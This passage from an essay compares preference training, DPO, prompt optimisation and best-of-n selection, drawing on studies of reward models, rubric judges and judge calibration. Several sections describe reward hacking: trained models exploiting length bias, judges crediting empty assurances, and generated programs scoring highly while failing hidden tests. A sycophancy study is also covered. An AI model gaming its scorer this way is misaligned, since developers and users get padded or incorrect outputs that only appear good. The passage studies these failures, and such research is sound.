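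$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is impossible to compute, but it is the same for every reply to the same question. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. In the table, training at β = 1 multiplied the best reply's probability by 3.43 and the help-page reply's by 0.464. The logarithms of these two numbers differ by 2, which is also the difference between the two replies' rewards.

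DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model, $\pi_\theta$, on the recorded choices. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the penalty is

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right).$$

DPO uses the same loss that trains a reward model, but with its implicit reward in place of a learned one. Each update gives the most weight to the preference pairs that the model currently gets most wrong.

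The penalty depends only on the gap between the two replies. Training can therefore reduce it while both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The probability they lose goes to replies that no rater has compared.

### When the two routes part

The derivation shows that DPO and the reward-model route have the same optimum, but only if the language model can represent it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when it can't. There are three answers, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable number. Raising that number makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. The model starts by giving all three answers equal probability, and nearly all the comparisons are between the first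 answer and the third.

The raters correctly prefer the first answer to the third. DPO can fit those choices only by raising the number, which also makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. With β = 2, the first answer's probability rises from 33% to about 51%, the second's falls to 19%, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.88. Unlimited data with this mix of comparisons would not help. A correct reward model would score the second answer highest, and training would lower the number. Real language models have billions of adjustable numbers, but they still can't set the probability of every possible reply independently.

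*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025), from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares training through a reward model with DPO when one or both models are too limited. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model can't represent the best behaviour, training through a reward model does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model falls short, DPO has the advantage. If both fall short, either method can do better. Experiments on a language model with 774 million weights fitted these predictions. The researchers weakened the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

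They also found that DPO needs more data. When they cut the number of comparisons from 9,000 towards 1,000, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than the reward implied by a DPO-trained model. Their explanation is that people's preferences often depend on a few features, which a reward model can pick out directly. DPO has to express the same preferences through the probability of every successive token, which is more complicated to learn.

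*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning often gives better results than training directly on the preference data, even though the reward model can't contain more information than that data. The paper finds most support for the explanation that judging an answer can be easier to learn than producing one. The reward model learns the easier skill first, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that score well under it.

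Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate a different problem in the starting model. The KL penalty can be strong enough that even the exact optimum still favours the reply that people rejected. In the headphones example at β = 1, the curt reply overtakes the help-page reply because its reward is higher by 1. If the gap were only 0.5, it would stay behind. In general, the preferred reply ends up ahead only if

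$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

With Llama 3 8B Instruct and β = 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs in a standard dataset violated this condition. Length may explain some of these violations, since each added token lowers a reply's probability. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and the reward-model route share an objective only if the condition holds for every pair.

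This conclusion seems too strong. They accept in their appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid either way. The divergence they describe occurs because DPO's penalty on a pair keeps falling as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other, so with one fixed label per pair there is no finite optimum. This is true whichever reply the starting model favoured. If many raters judged each pair and disagreed as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, there would be a finite optimum. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this optimum matches that of the reward-model route whenever the language model can represent the reward.

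The experiments are more convincing as a practical warning. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on rejected replies from 20% to 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat replies, DPO's length-adjusted win rate was between 15% and 17%. A variant of DPO that requires the preferred reply to win by a margin scored between 24% and 28%. A developer who plans to use DPO should therefore start with a reasonably good model.

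All of these results compare ways of training preferences into a model's weights, so they are not evidence about whether changing the weights works better than changing the prompt.

### The argument from reach

The most direct argument for preference training is that it can make rare behaviour common. In the headphones example, the assistant gave a particular reply one time in ten before training and 19 times in 20 afterwards. To get the same result with a prompt, a company would have to find words that reliably produce the behaviour, whereas training needs only a scorer that recognises the behaviour when it appears.

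Preference training can reinforce a behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it. *What Broke &amp; Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". The exact solution has the same limit, because a reply that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Had the best reply started at one in a million, even β = 0.25 would have left it well below 0.1%. Preference training is therefore open to a version of the objection made to prompts, that they bring out abilities the model already has. Its advocates can answer that supervised fine-tuning on new examples can supply what is missing, and that repeated updates let a model build on behaviour that was once too rare to matter.

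Supporters also point out that the trained model needs no instructions to produce the new behaviour, which avoids the running costs of a long prompt and leaves more room for other text. The model keeps this behaviour if another team builds a product on it and writes a new prompt.

Supporters also expect training to improve replies to requests unlike its examples, because every reply depends on the weights. Chang and colleagues trained a model on 75,815 conversational prompts from the public HH-RLHF dataset, whose preferred replies average only 79 tokens. They then tested it on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended requests, with another language model as the judge. Its win rate against a fixed older model rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. This is good evidence that the effects of preference training can spread to unfamiliar requests.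 However, they didn't test an optimised prompt on the same model, so the result doesn't show that training generalises more widely than a prompt would.

The broad effect of preference training can also be harmful. In an earlier run, Chang and colleagues trained on the same dataset with faulty examples still in it, and the model became noticeably worse at coding and following instructions.

Another argument for preference training is that tastes can be hard to define. A support manager may be sure that one reply sounds condescending and another doesn't, yet fail to write a criterion that separates them. With enough comparisons, a reward model can learn the difference without a definition. This is probably the best argument for learning the scorer from preferences, but it is a weaker argument for changing weights, because the prompt search of Lin and colleagues also learned from choices and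 left the language model frozen. The argument supports preference training in particular only if some tastes are as hard to convey in a prompt as in a rubric. That is plausible for tone and style, where an instruction such as "don't be condescending" leaves the model largely to judge for itself what sounds condescending.

Finally, preference training lets a developer measure and control the trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. In the headphones example, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises reward by 0.88 and KL divergence by 1.72, and the developer can choose any β in between. Most prompt optimisers neither measure nor limit how far a new prompt moves the outputs. KL divergence is an average over replies, though, so a small value doesn't guarantee that each individual answer stays close to the original.

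### Cost, access and inspection

Preference training takes more work than running a prompt optimiser. According to Gopalan and colleagues, using a reward model means training a separate model, repeatedly generating replies, and tuning sensitive settings such as β and the learning rate. DPO avoids most of this, but it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. A developer can also use an existing reward model. Chang and colleagues used a public one with eight billion weights and paid for no new human labels. They released their model after only 29 iterations of reinforcement learning, whereas their supervised fine-tuning occupied 64 machines with eight processors each for about 13 days. But reinforcement learning on a model the size of theirs still needs a cluster.

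Preference training requires access to the weights, which rules out many closed models, but many teams can still train a public base model. Chang and colleagues started from one with 106 billion weights.

The results are also harder to inspect and correct, because there is no sentence to find and delete. The company can restore the previous weights, but that also undoes everything else it gained from the run. In regulated uses, according to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), a change to all the weights calls for retesting the whole system. The reward model needs its own validation, and any update to it counts as a separate change, because it redefines the target for all later training. DPO has no separate reward model to validate, but the whole system still needs retesting.

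Supporters of preference training reply that a prompt also has to be tested, even though people can read it. For example, adding facts about honey and dolphins to a prompt made GPT-5 Mini much worse at mathematics. They have a point, but when something goes wrong, the company can at least start by reading the prompt.

### Errors in the reward model

The most serious objection is that training reinforces the reward model's mistakes as strongly as its correct judgements. Miao and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to features that happen to accompany good answers in the training data. The best known is length. In one of the datasets that Chang and colleagues examined, preferred replies averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624. A reward model could predict many of those choices from length alone, and a language model trained against it would learn to ramble. Miao and colleagues report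 that quality typically improves early in training and then deteriorates as the model exploits more of these mistakes, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

Several defences reduce these errors without removing them. Developers can use a larger reward model or average several, clean the comparison data, subtract points for length, or raise β to keep the model closer to its starting point. Miao and colleagues object that the usual KL penalty restrains harmless changes along with harmful ones. They instead train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, then penalise replies that look like outliers in its compressed internal representation. In their tests, this produced better replies than the standard method.

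### Where laboratories now place this stage

Some developers skip preference training wherever a program can check the answer. *What Broke &amp; Why* describes a common path that goes directly from an instruction-following model to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) takes this path because every prompt in its training data has a programmatic test. It reports avoiding a learned reward model because the noise from one could dominate the training signal.

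Chang and colleagues keep preference training but put it last of eight stages. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following, and then three stages of tool-use training. Among the reinforcement learning stages, reasoning and coding come first because their rewards are the hardest to game, so the model spends as little time as possible training against a score it could exploit. Instruction following also runs early, even though it is scored by a judge with a rubric, because the task is close to what the model already does and offers few ways to exploit the judge.

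They kept the preference training stage because the model's final replies had grown longer during earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because nothing had yet checked them for harmful or incoherent content. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's own current replies, and they reduced the reward for replies that were too long.

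The team tried several kinds of prompts, and simple conversational ones worked best. With these, the mathematics and instruction-following scores tracked during the run moved by at most 1.3 points. A more varied dataset raised the reward only slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts that required complicated constraints or tool use failed because the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether a reply met the requirements.

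Even after this gain, Rufus-Air scored 53.0% on the creative writing test, while the version trained by the base model's original developer scored 60.3%. Chang and colleagues have not yet tried a reward model tuned for style.

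## The case that the scorer matters more than what is changed

Chang and colleagues took into account that scores can be exploited when they ordered their training stages. The third position is that this concern applies to every method that optimises a score, and that errors in the scorer affect the outcome more than whether the optimiser changes text or weights.

Wahi develops this view by adding a third thing a developer can change, the choice of which reply to return. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n replies to a question, the scorer rates them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The prompt and weights do not change.

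Suppose the support assistant's judge scores long replies higher without checking that they are correct. Preference training makes long replies more likely, selection returns the longest reply in each batch, and a prompt optimiser adds an instruction to explain everything in detail. Customers get padded answers in all three cases.

Scoring errors can do damage when they give some bad replies higher scores than good ones and the optimiser can make those bad replies more common. An error that adds the same amount to every score makes no difference.

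### Distance is a poor guide

Training can usually change a model's behaviour in more ways than a prompt can, but it doesn't necessarily exploit a faulty scorer more severely. Wahi gives an example with three possible replies, each with a starting probability of 1/3. All three are worthless, but the scorer gives the second a 1 and the others 0. The average proxy score minus the average true quality is therefore the probability of the second reply.

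| Behaviour | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | KL divergence from the start | Proxy score minus true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Method A's alternative | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Method B's alternative | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Each method can either keep the starting behaviour or switch to its one alternative. Method A's switch is about 20 times as large a change as method B's, but it only moves away from the overrated reply, so its gap never exceeds its starting value of 0.333. Method B's switch barely changes the behaviour, yet it reaches a gap of 0.400.

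### Two scorers that reverse the ranking

Wahi's larger example has five possible outputs and two faulty scorers.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates d and e, which are poor but rare, like a judge that can be fooled by a kind of answer the model seldom gives. Proxy B overrates a, which is worthless and makes up half of all outputs, like a judge that rewards the support assistant's habit of sending customers to the help page.

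Flexible optimisation stands in for weight training. It follows the exact solution for preference training, with β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities, as low as 0.05. Selection uses up to 4,096 candidates. A restricted family of behaviours stands in for prompts. Each behaviour multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{tf}$ and rescales them, where $f$ is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for outputs a to e, and $t$ lies between −2 and 2. Changing $t$ can shift probability towards either end of the list, but it can't adjust each output separately.

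Under proxy A, flexible optimisation first raises true quality from 0.3085 to 0.666, mainly by making c more common. As β falls further, d and e displace c, and quality drops to 0.398. With selection, quality peaks at 0.680 with eight candidates, then falls towards 0.100 as more are added, because a large enough batch almost always contains an e. The restricted family ends at 0.603 because it cannot concentrate on e.

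Under proxy B, the true quality of the same restricted family falls from 0.3085 to 0.042, while its proxy score rises from 0.75 to 0.87. The overrated output is already common, so even a limited method can make it dominate. Flexible optimisation also gets worse, but its true quality is still about 0.095 when β is 0.05.

These are constructed distributions, not experiments on language models. Real prompts don't shift behaviour along one fixed line, and the stopping points are arbitrary. With an even smaller β, flexible optimisation under proxy B would end near zero. The example shows that changing where the scorer errs can reverse the ranking of methods, but not that this happens often.

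### Checklists against reward models

If the scorer matters this much, a developer needs to know whether a written rubric is a better scorer than a learned reward model. The best evidence comes from studies that train weights the same way with both, changing only the scorer.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports the most direct test. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, wrote two replies to each of many real user requests. A scorer picked the better reply in each pair, and the researchers ran DPO on the 40% of pairs with the widest differences. They then repeated the process with other scorers.

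The checklist scorer used a separate list of yes-or-no requirements for each request. A judge model with 72 billion weights rated how well a reply met each requirement, averaging 25 ratings. A small program helped check items such as a required word. The alternative scorers included two public reward models, Skywork with 27 billion weights and ArmoRM with eight billion, and the same judge without a checklist.

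| Test | Before training | Checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all requirements met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| InFoBench, requirements met | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| IFEval, strict, per prompt | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted win rate | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 |

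Only the checklist improved every result, though its gain on IFEval was negligible. Skywork did better than the checklist on the last two tests, which measure general conversation. The first three tests, like the checklists, measure whether a reply meets stated requirements, so the results don't fully support the paper's title. The checklist's advantage over the reward models may also come partly from its larger judge. Comparing it with the same judge without a checklist avoids that problem. In that comparison, the checklist scored 5 points higher on FollowBench and 3.7 higher on AlpacaEval.

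The reward models picked the preferred reply more often than the checklist scorer on RewardBench, a standard test of scorers. On its safety questions, Skywork was right 93.0% of the time and the checklist scorer 71.4%. So a scorer can predict preferences better than another and still be worse to train on.

The wording of the checklists mattered too. The researchers normally built them from how sample replies failed. When they built them from the request alone, the FollowBench score was 72.8 instead of 75.3. In early runs the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added to every checklist a requirement that the reply address the request directly. The grading took about four days on eight processors, compared with three hours for the training.

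*Open Rubric System* (2026) makes a similar comparison, training a model of 235 billion weights by reinforcement learning and changing only the scorer. Scoring each reply separately against written principles improved modestly on a learned reward model. Comparing replies in pairs, with criteria adapted to each pair, gave a clearly larger improvement. Much of the benefit seems to come from comparing replies, not just from writing down the criteria.

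Gunjal and colleagues used judges without rubrics as their baselines, so their gains don't show that rubrics beat learned reward models. In one set of medical runs, training on a judge's rating alone gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics gave 32.0% when written without reference answers and 35.9% when written from them. A rubric alone therefore worked about as well as a reference answer alone. The support company's rubric, which has the same four items for every question, most resembles the single generic list that did worse in their main experiments.

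Wang and Xiong tested adding written rules to a reward model. Llama 3 8B trained with the reward model alone had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.1% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, or 16.8% with settings chosen to control length. Adding the rules raised the win rate to 21.6%. During a second pass through the data, performance on the training task began to fall in the run with the reward model alone but stayed stable in the run with rules.

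However, their judge counted a rule as met only if the reply was also concise. Without that condition and a rescaling of the rule score, the method did no better than the length-controlled baseline, so much of the gain may have come from discouraging long replies. The result supports combining the two kinds of scorer more than replacing one with the other. Similarly, the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that mixing program-checked rewards with rubric rewards outperformed either alone.

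### The same rubric with a different judge

A rubric's effect also depends on the judge that applies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on medical and science questions with the same rubrics and settings but different judges. GPT-4o mini, the weaker judge, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

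All three panel members rejected some of the criteria that the judge newly marked as met during training. On medical questions, the share rejected by all three rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

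Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They passed replies that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that a reply never made, and accepted text on the right topic that missed the specific point. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies another weakness, "Vacuous Credit", in which judges give high scores to empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

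A better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. Training on these rubrics taught the model to ramble, which developers often complain that learned reward models do too.

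Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded a reply for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. Their evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and they ran each configuration only once. Adding penalties may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%, possibly because the model-written pitfalls were too vague to catch real mistakes.

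Recent work tries to repair the scorer at several points. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects defects in a rubric before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out part of the rubric at each step to make it harder to exploit. Yazdani and colleagues use a statistical model to combine the verdicts instead of adding up points, which raised their average criterion score by 1.7 points over standard GRPO. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so they can see when training begins to exploit them.

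### Calibrating a judge

A judge model's scores can depend on how it has to write its answer, even when the model and rubric stay the same. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes six rounds of work to make a judge's 1-to-5 ratings of the code in 54 software repositories match a set of reference ratings.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
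|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for one kind of memory leak | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the rubric's content gained nothing. The sixth left the wording alone and made the judge write its rationale before its score, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi's explanation is that a judge that gives its score first will then write reasons to justify it.

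The evidence is thin, though. Exact matches rose from 23 to 28 out of 54 repositories, and the original prompt already had 25. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the repositories. A model calibrated to their scores supplied the other 39 reference ratings, so the campaign mostly measured agreement with another model. The prompt had also reached 80% agreement on the small subset used to tune it, far above its result on the full set.

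Some of the judge's mistakes came from misinterpreting code rather than overlooking it. One library contained hard-coded passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge described the error handling as defensive and gave the library 4 out of 5. Telling the judge to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

Rewriting a rubric can work when the optimiser has more feedback, although the gain may not last. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, ran judges over streams of 500 turns from online shopping conversations and compared their scores with human ratings. At intervals, a stronger model wrote new rubrics using the ratings collected so far. Partway through, the researchers changed the mix of cases. In one setting, the median run had 58% less error than the original prompt before the change and 12% more just after it. By the end, after further rewrites, it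 had 25% less error than the original prompt.

The error jumped while the rubric and the judge stayed the same. A support company could see the same jump if a holiday sale suddenly brought in different questions. Kleinkop and colleagues call this judge drift and treat calibration as ongoing maintenance. Their experiment supplied human ratings immediately, which few companies could do.

### A judge that answers first

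A judge that writes its rationale before its verdict can still be swayed by the reply. A stricter procedure has the judge solve the task before it sees the reply, then accept the reply only if the answers match. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) found that none of 24 relevant default configurations in eight widely used evaluation frameworks used this procedure.

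Gozel tested the procedure on small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two with the highest scores became starting points for the next round. Half the score came from tests available to the search and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

On a task about merging intervals, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in the other got at least 0.8 from the judge but failed the hidden tests. The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to solve the task first, the number of such programs fell to zero in both runs.

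On a task about reading durations, the judge's own solution was wrong. Making the judge answer the task before scoring increased the number of high-scoring but incorrect programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. One run ended with programs that passed the same share of hidden tests as the judge's faulty solution. If the support company's judge answered with the wrong returns period, the same procedure would reject correct replies and reward those that repeated the judge's mistake.

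A more capable judge was not always safer. Without first answering the interval task itself, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave high scores to only 4 incorrect programs. It solved that task in all three tries, while Opus succeeded once. Gozel therefore recommends asking a judge to do the task before relying on its scores, a check that cost about 15 pence for Opus. The program-writing model's weights never changed, so the effect came from the judging. This strongly supports the third position, although only two of the four tasks left room for a difference.

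### What the choice of method still decides

These studies hold the method fixed and vary the scorer. They establish that the scorer has a large effect, but showing that it matters more than the choice between prompt optimisation and preference training would also require experiments that hold the scorer fixed and vary the method.

The method still determines which of the scorer's errors an optimiser can reach. Wahi proves that if one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its largest possible gap between proxy score and true quality is at least as large. Training's worst case is therefore at least as bad as prompting's whenever training can reproduce every behaviour the available prompts can produce. But training may never find that worst case, while a prompt can describe an exploit in one sentence. Selection can return only what the model already writes, and a larger batch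 is more likely to include a rare output. Output e, which has a probability of 0.5%, appears in about 4% of batches of eight and more than 99% of batches of 1,000.

In preference training, limiting KL divergence also limits how much the scorer's average error can grow. Limiting the length of a prompt edit gives no such guarantee, but someone reading the edit may notice a copied test answer or an imitation of the judge's vocabulary.

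Wahi accepts that these differences matter and suggests choosing a method based on the change required. Selection suits a model that already produces good replies fairly often. Prompt optimisation is attractive when an instruction or example can express what is missing, and weight training is attractive when prompting can't produce the behaviour reliably.

Many systems combine the methods, which can make an error harder to remove. A prompt may make an exploit more common, selection may then favour it, and training on the selected replies may build it into the weights. Restoring the old prompt will not remove it from there. Wahi recommends testing the combined system even if each part has passed its own tests.

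## Which approach improves performance more reliably

Few studies have tested prompt optimisation and weight training on the same tasks. The best-known one compares GEPA, a prompt optimiser, with reinforcement learning, but the reward used in training is a task score, not a prediction of what people prefer.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

*GEPA* reports results for Qwen3 8B on six tasks. HotpotQA and HoVer involve several rounds of document search, to answer a question in HotpotQA and to check a claim in HoVer. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. In PUPA, a model has to get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private information. AIME and LiveBench-Math test mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed for training by adding a small set of new weights and adjusting only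 those.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

Nearly all of GEPA's 6-point average lead comes from the two document-search tasks, where it led by 19 and 14 points. On the other four tasks, its lead averaged 0.7 points. GRPO won by 6 points on AIME, but that is only about two of the test's 30 problems. One likely reason GEPA's lead was larger on document search is that HotpotQA's original prompt had no search strategy. GEPA could add one in a few sentences, while GRPO had to discover one by trial and error.

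The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The search continued to 3,593 rollouts in total because nobody could know at the time that no better prompt would follow. Over its full budgets, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO's 24,000.

GRPO may also have had too few rollouts. It improved the HotpotQA score by only one point, and *GEPA* notes that recent work with GRPO often uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Training all the weights gave a similar result, so LoRA probably doesn't explain the small gain.

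GRPO and GEPA maximised the same task score, so this comparison of prompt optimisation with weight updates is fairer than most, although only GEPA received written comments. It is weak evidence about preference training, because the GRPO runs used no preferences or reward model. A learned reward would have added its own errors, so preference training might have done worse on these tasks. But developers mainly use preference training when no task score exists, and the experiment doesn't cover that case.

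### A target closer to human preferences

Advice about personal conflicts has no agreed correct answers to score against. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies the tendency of language models to approve of users' actions more often than people would. The measure is the endorsement rate, the share of replies that endorse the user's action among those that clearly endorse or criticise it. On the paper's general advice questions, the endorsement rate was about 50% for human replies and 82.6% for Qwen3 8B's.

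The PlurPO method builds its own preference pairs. For each question, a frozen copy of the model names three people whom the user's action might affect. The model being trained writes ten replies, some of them from those people's points of view. The frozen copy then judges whether each person, and the user, would accept each reply. PlurPO treats a reply that everyone accepts as better than one that anybody vetoes. It trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO that has an extra term to directly raise the probability of the preferred reply. After three rounds, the model's endorsement rate was 48.9%.

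The researchers also ran GEPA on the same model, with GPT-5 mini proposing the prompts. In one version, a reply scored 1 if its stance matched that of the human reply to the same question, and 0 otherwise. GEPA had a limit of about 8,000 scored replies and never found an instruction better than the original. In the other version, the score measured how close the model's overall endorsement rate was to the human rate. That search stopped after ten proposals, none of which helped.

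| Method, with Qwen3 8B | Endorsement rate on advice questions | Endorsement rate on statements of harmful intent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.6% | 0% |
| No change | 82.6% | 52.3% |
| GEPA, either version | 82.6% | not tested |
| Five human replies as demonstrations | 84.0% | not tested |
| Instruction to consider other people affected | 68.1% | 12.7% |
| DPO on pairs inferred from human replies | 89.4% | 8.4% |
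| PlurPO | 48.9% | 2.8% |

Demonstrations alone did not help, even with the best-performing choice of two, five or ten examples. GEPA's failure is harder to interpret, because a single handwritten sentence telling the model to consider the other people affected and answer objectively lowered the endorsement rate to 68.1%. That figure is imprecise, as it is based on only 91 replies that took a clear stance, but it suggests that better prompts existed and GEPA's search did not find them.

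Preference training also failed when the pairs were poor. One DPO run built its pairs from the same human replies as GEPA's first version, and in each pair the preferred reply matched the human reply's stance while the other didn't. By the third pass the model ranked every training pair correctly, yet its endorsement rate on new advice questions had risen. Changing the prompt and changing the weights therefore both failed with similar information. Another run kept the rest of PlurPO's procedure but asked the model which reply it preferred, without simulating anybody, and ended at 88.9%. This suggests that PlurPO's success depends a lot on how it builds its pairs, which fits the view that the scorer matters more than whether it is used to change the prompt or the weights.

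PlurPO also relied on human data, because the researchers chose its prompts and settings to match the human endorsement rate on a separate set of advice questions. The settings made a large difference. The human rate on that set was 52.7%. Ordinary DPO on PlurPO's pairs gave 80.2%, and adding the extra term at its chosen strength lowered this to 57.3%. Without a final clean-up step, the endorsement rate on the test questions was 83.4% after one round, 70.1% after two and 45.0% after three. A fourth round might well have made the model too critical. On posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the trained model blamed more of the innocent posters but cleared far fewer of the guilty ones, 34.1% instead of 75.0%.

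Across four model families, PlurPO reduced the average gap to the human endorsement rate from 17.8 points to 8.0. However, Granite 4.1 8B already matched the human rate before training, and the original procedure produced no training signal with Llama 3.1 8B because the simulated people vetoed every reply. The researchers had to use a coding agent to adjust the prompts and settings for each new family. They tested GEPA only on Qwen3 8B, so we don't know whether it would have failed on the others.

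### Preference pairs turned into a prompt

PlurPO and GEPA learned from different scores. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison because it uses preference pairs from the same datasets either to write a prompt or to train weights.

To write the prompt, a language model reads 20 preference pairs and proposes rules that would explain the choices. The method merges similar rules, checks them on other pairs and ranks them by accuracy and how often they apply. Another model turns the best rules into a system prompt of 150 to 300 words. The preference training uses DPO with LoRA on about 1,000 pairs. Both approaches start from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, and a separate model, GLM-5.1, judges the replies.

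| Preferences about | Prompt beats original model | DPO beats original model | Prompt beats DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | 66% | 71% | 83% |
| Code correctness | 71% | 67% | 82% |
| Common misconceptions | 64% | 61% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 78% | 79% | 75% |
| Code security | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| Therapy replies | 84% | 81% | 71% |
| General requests | 55% | 70% | 58% |
| Average | 70% | 71% | 75% |

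The prompt's clear lead over DPO in the last column is hard to reconcile with the other two columns. On technical questions, DPO beat the original model slightly more often than the prompt did. If each method had a fixed strength, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the prompt should have beaten DPO about 44% of the time, but the judge preferred the prompt 83% of the time.

The judge may be part of the explanation. For 13% to 25% of instructions, depending on the dataset, its verdicts were circular, such as preferring the prompt to DPO, DPO to the original model, and the original model to the prompt. On calibration pairs with known preferences, it picked the right reply only 60% to 70% of the time. On the therapy data, it gave no usable verdict for about 70% of pairs. The safest conclusion is that a prompt written from 20 pairs improved on the original model about as much as this DPO run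 did.

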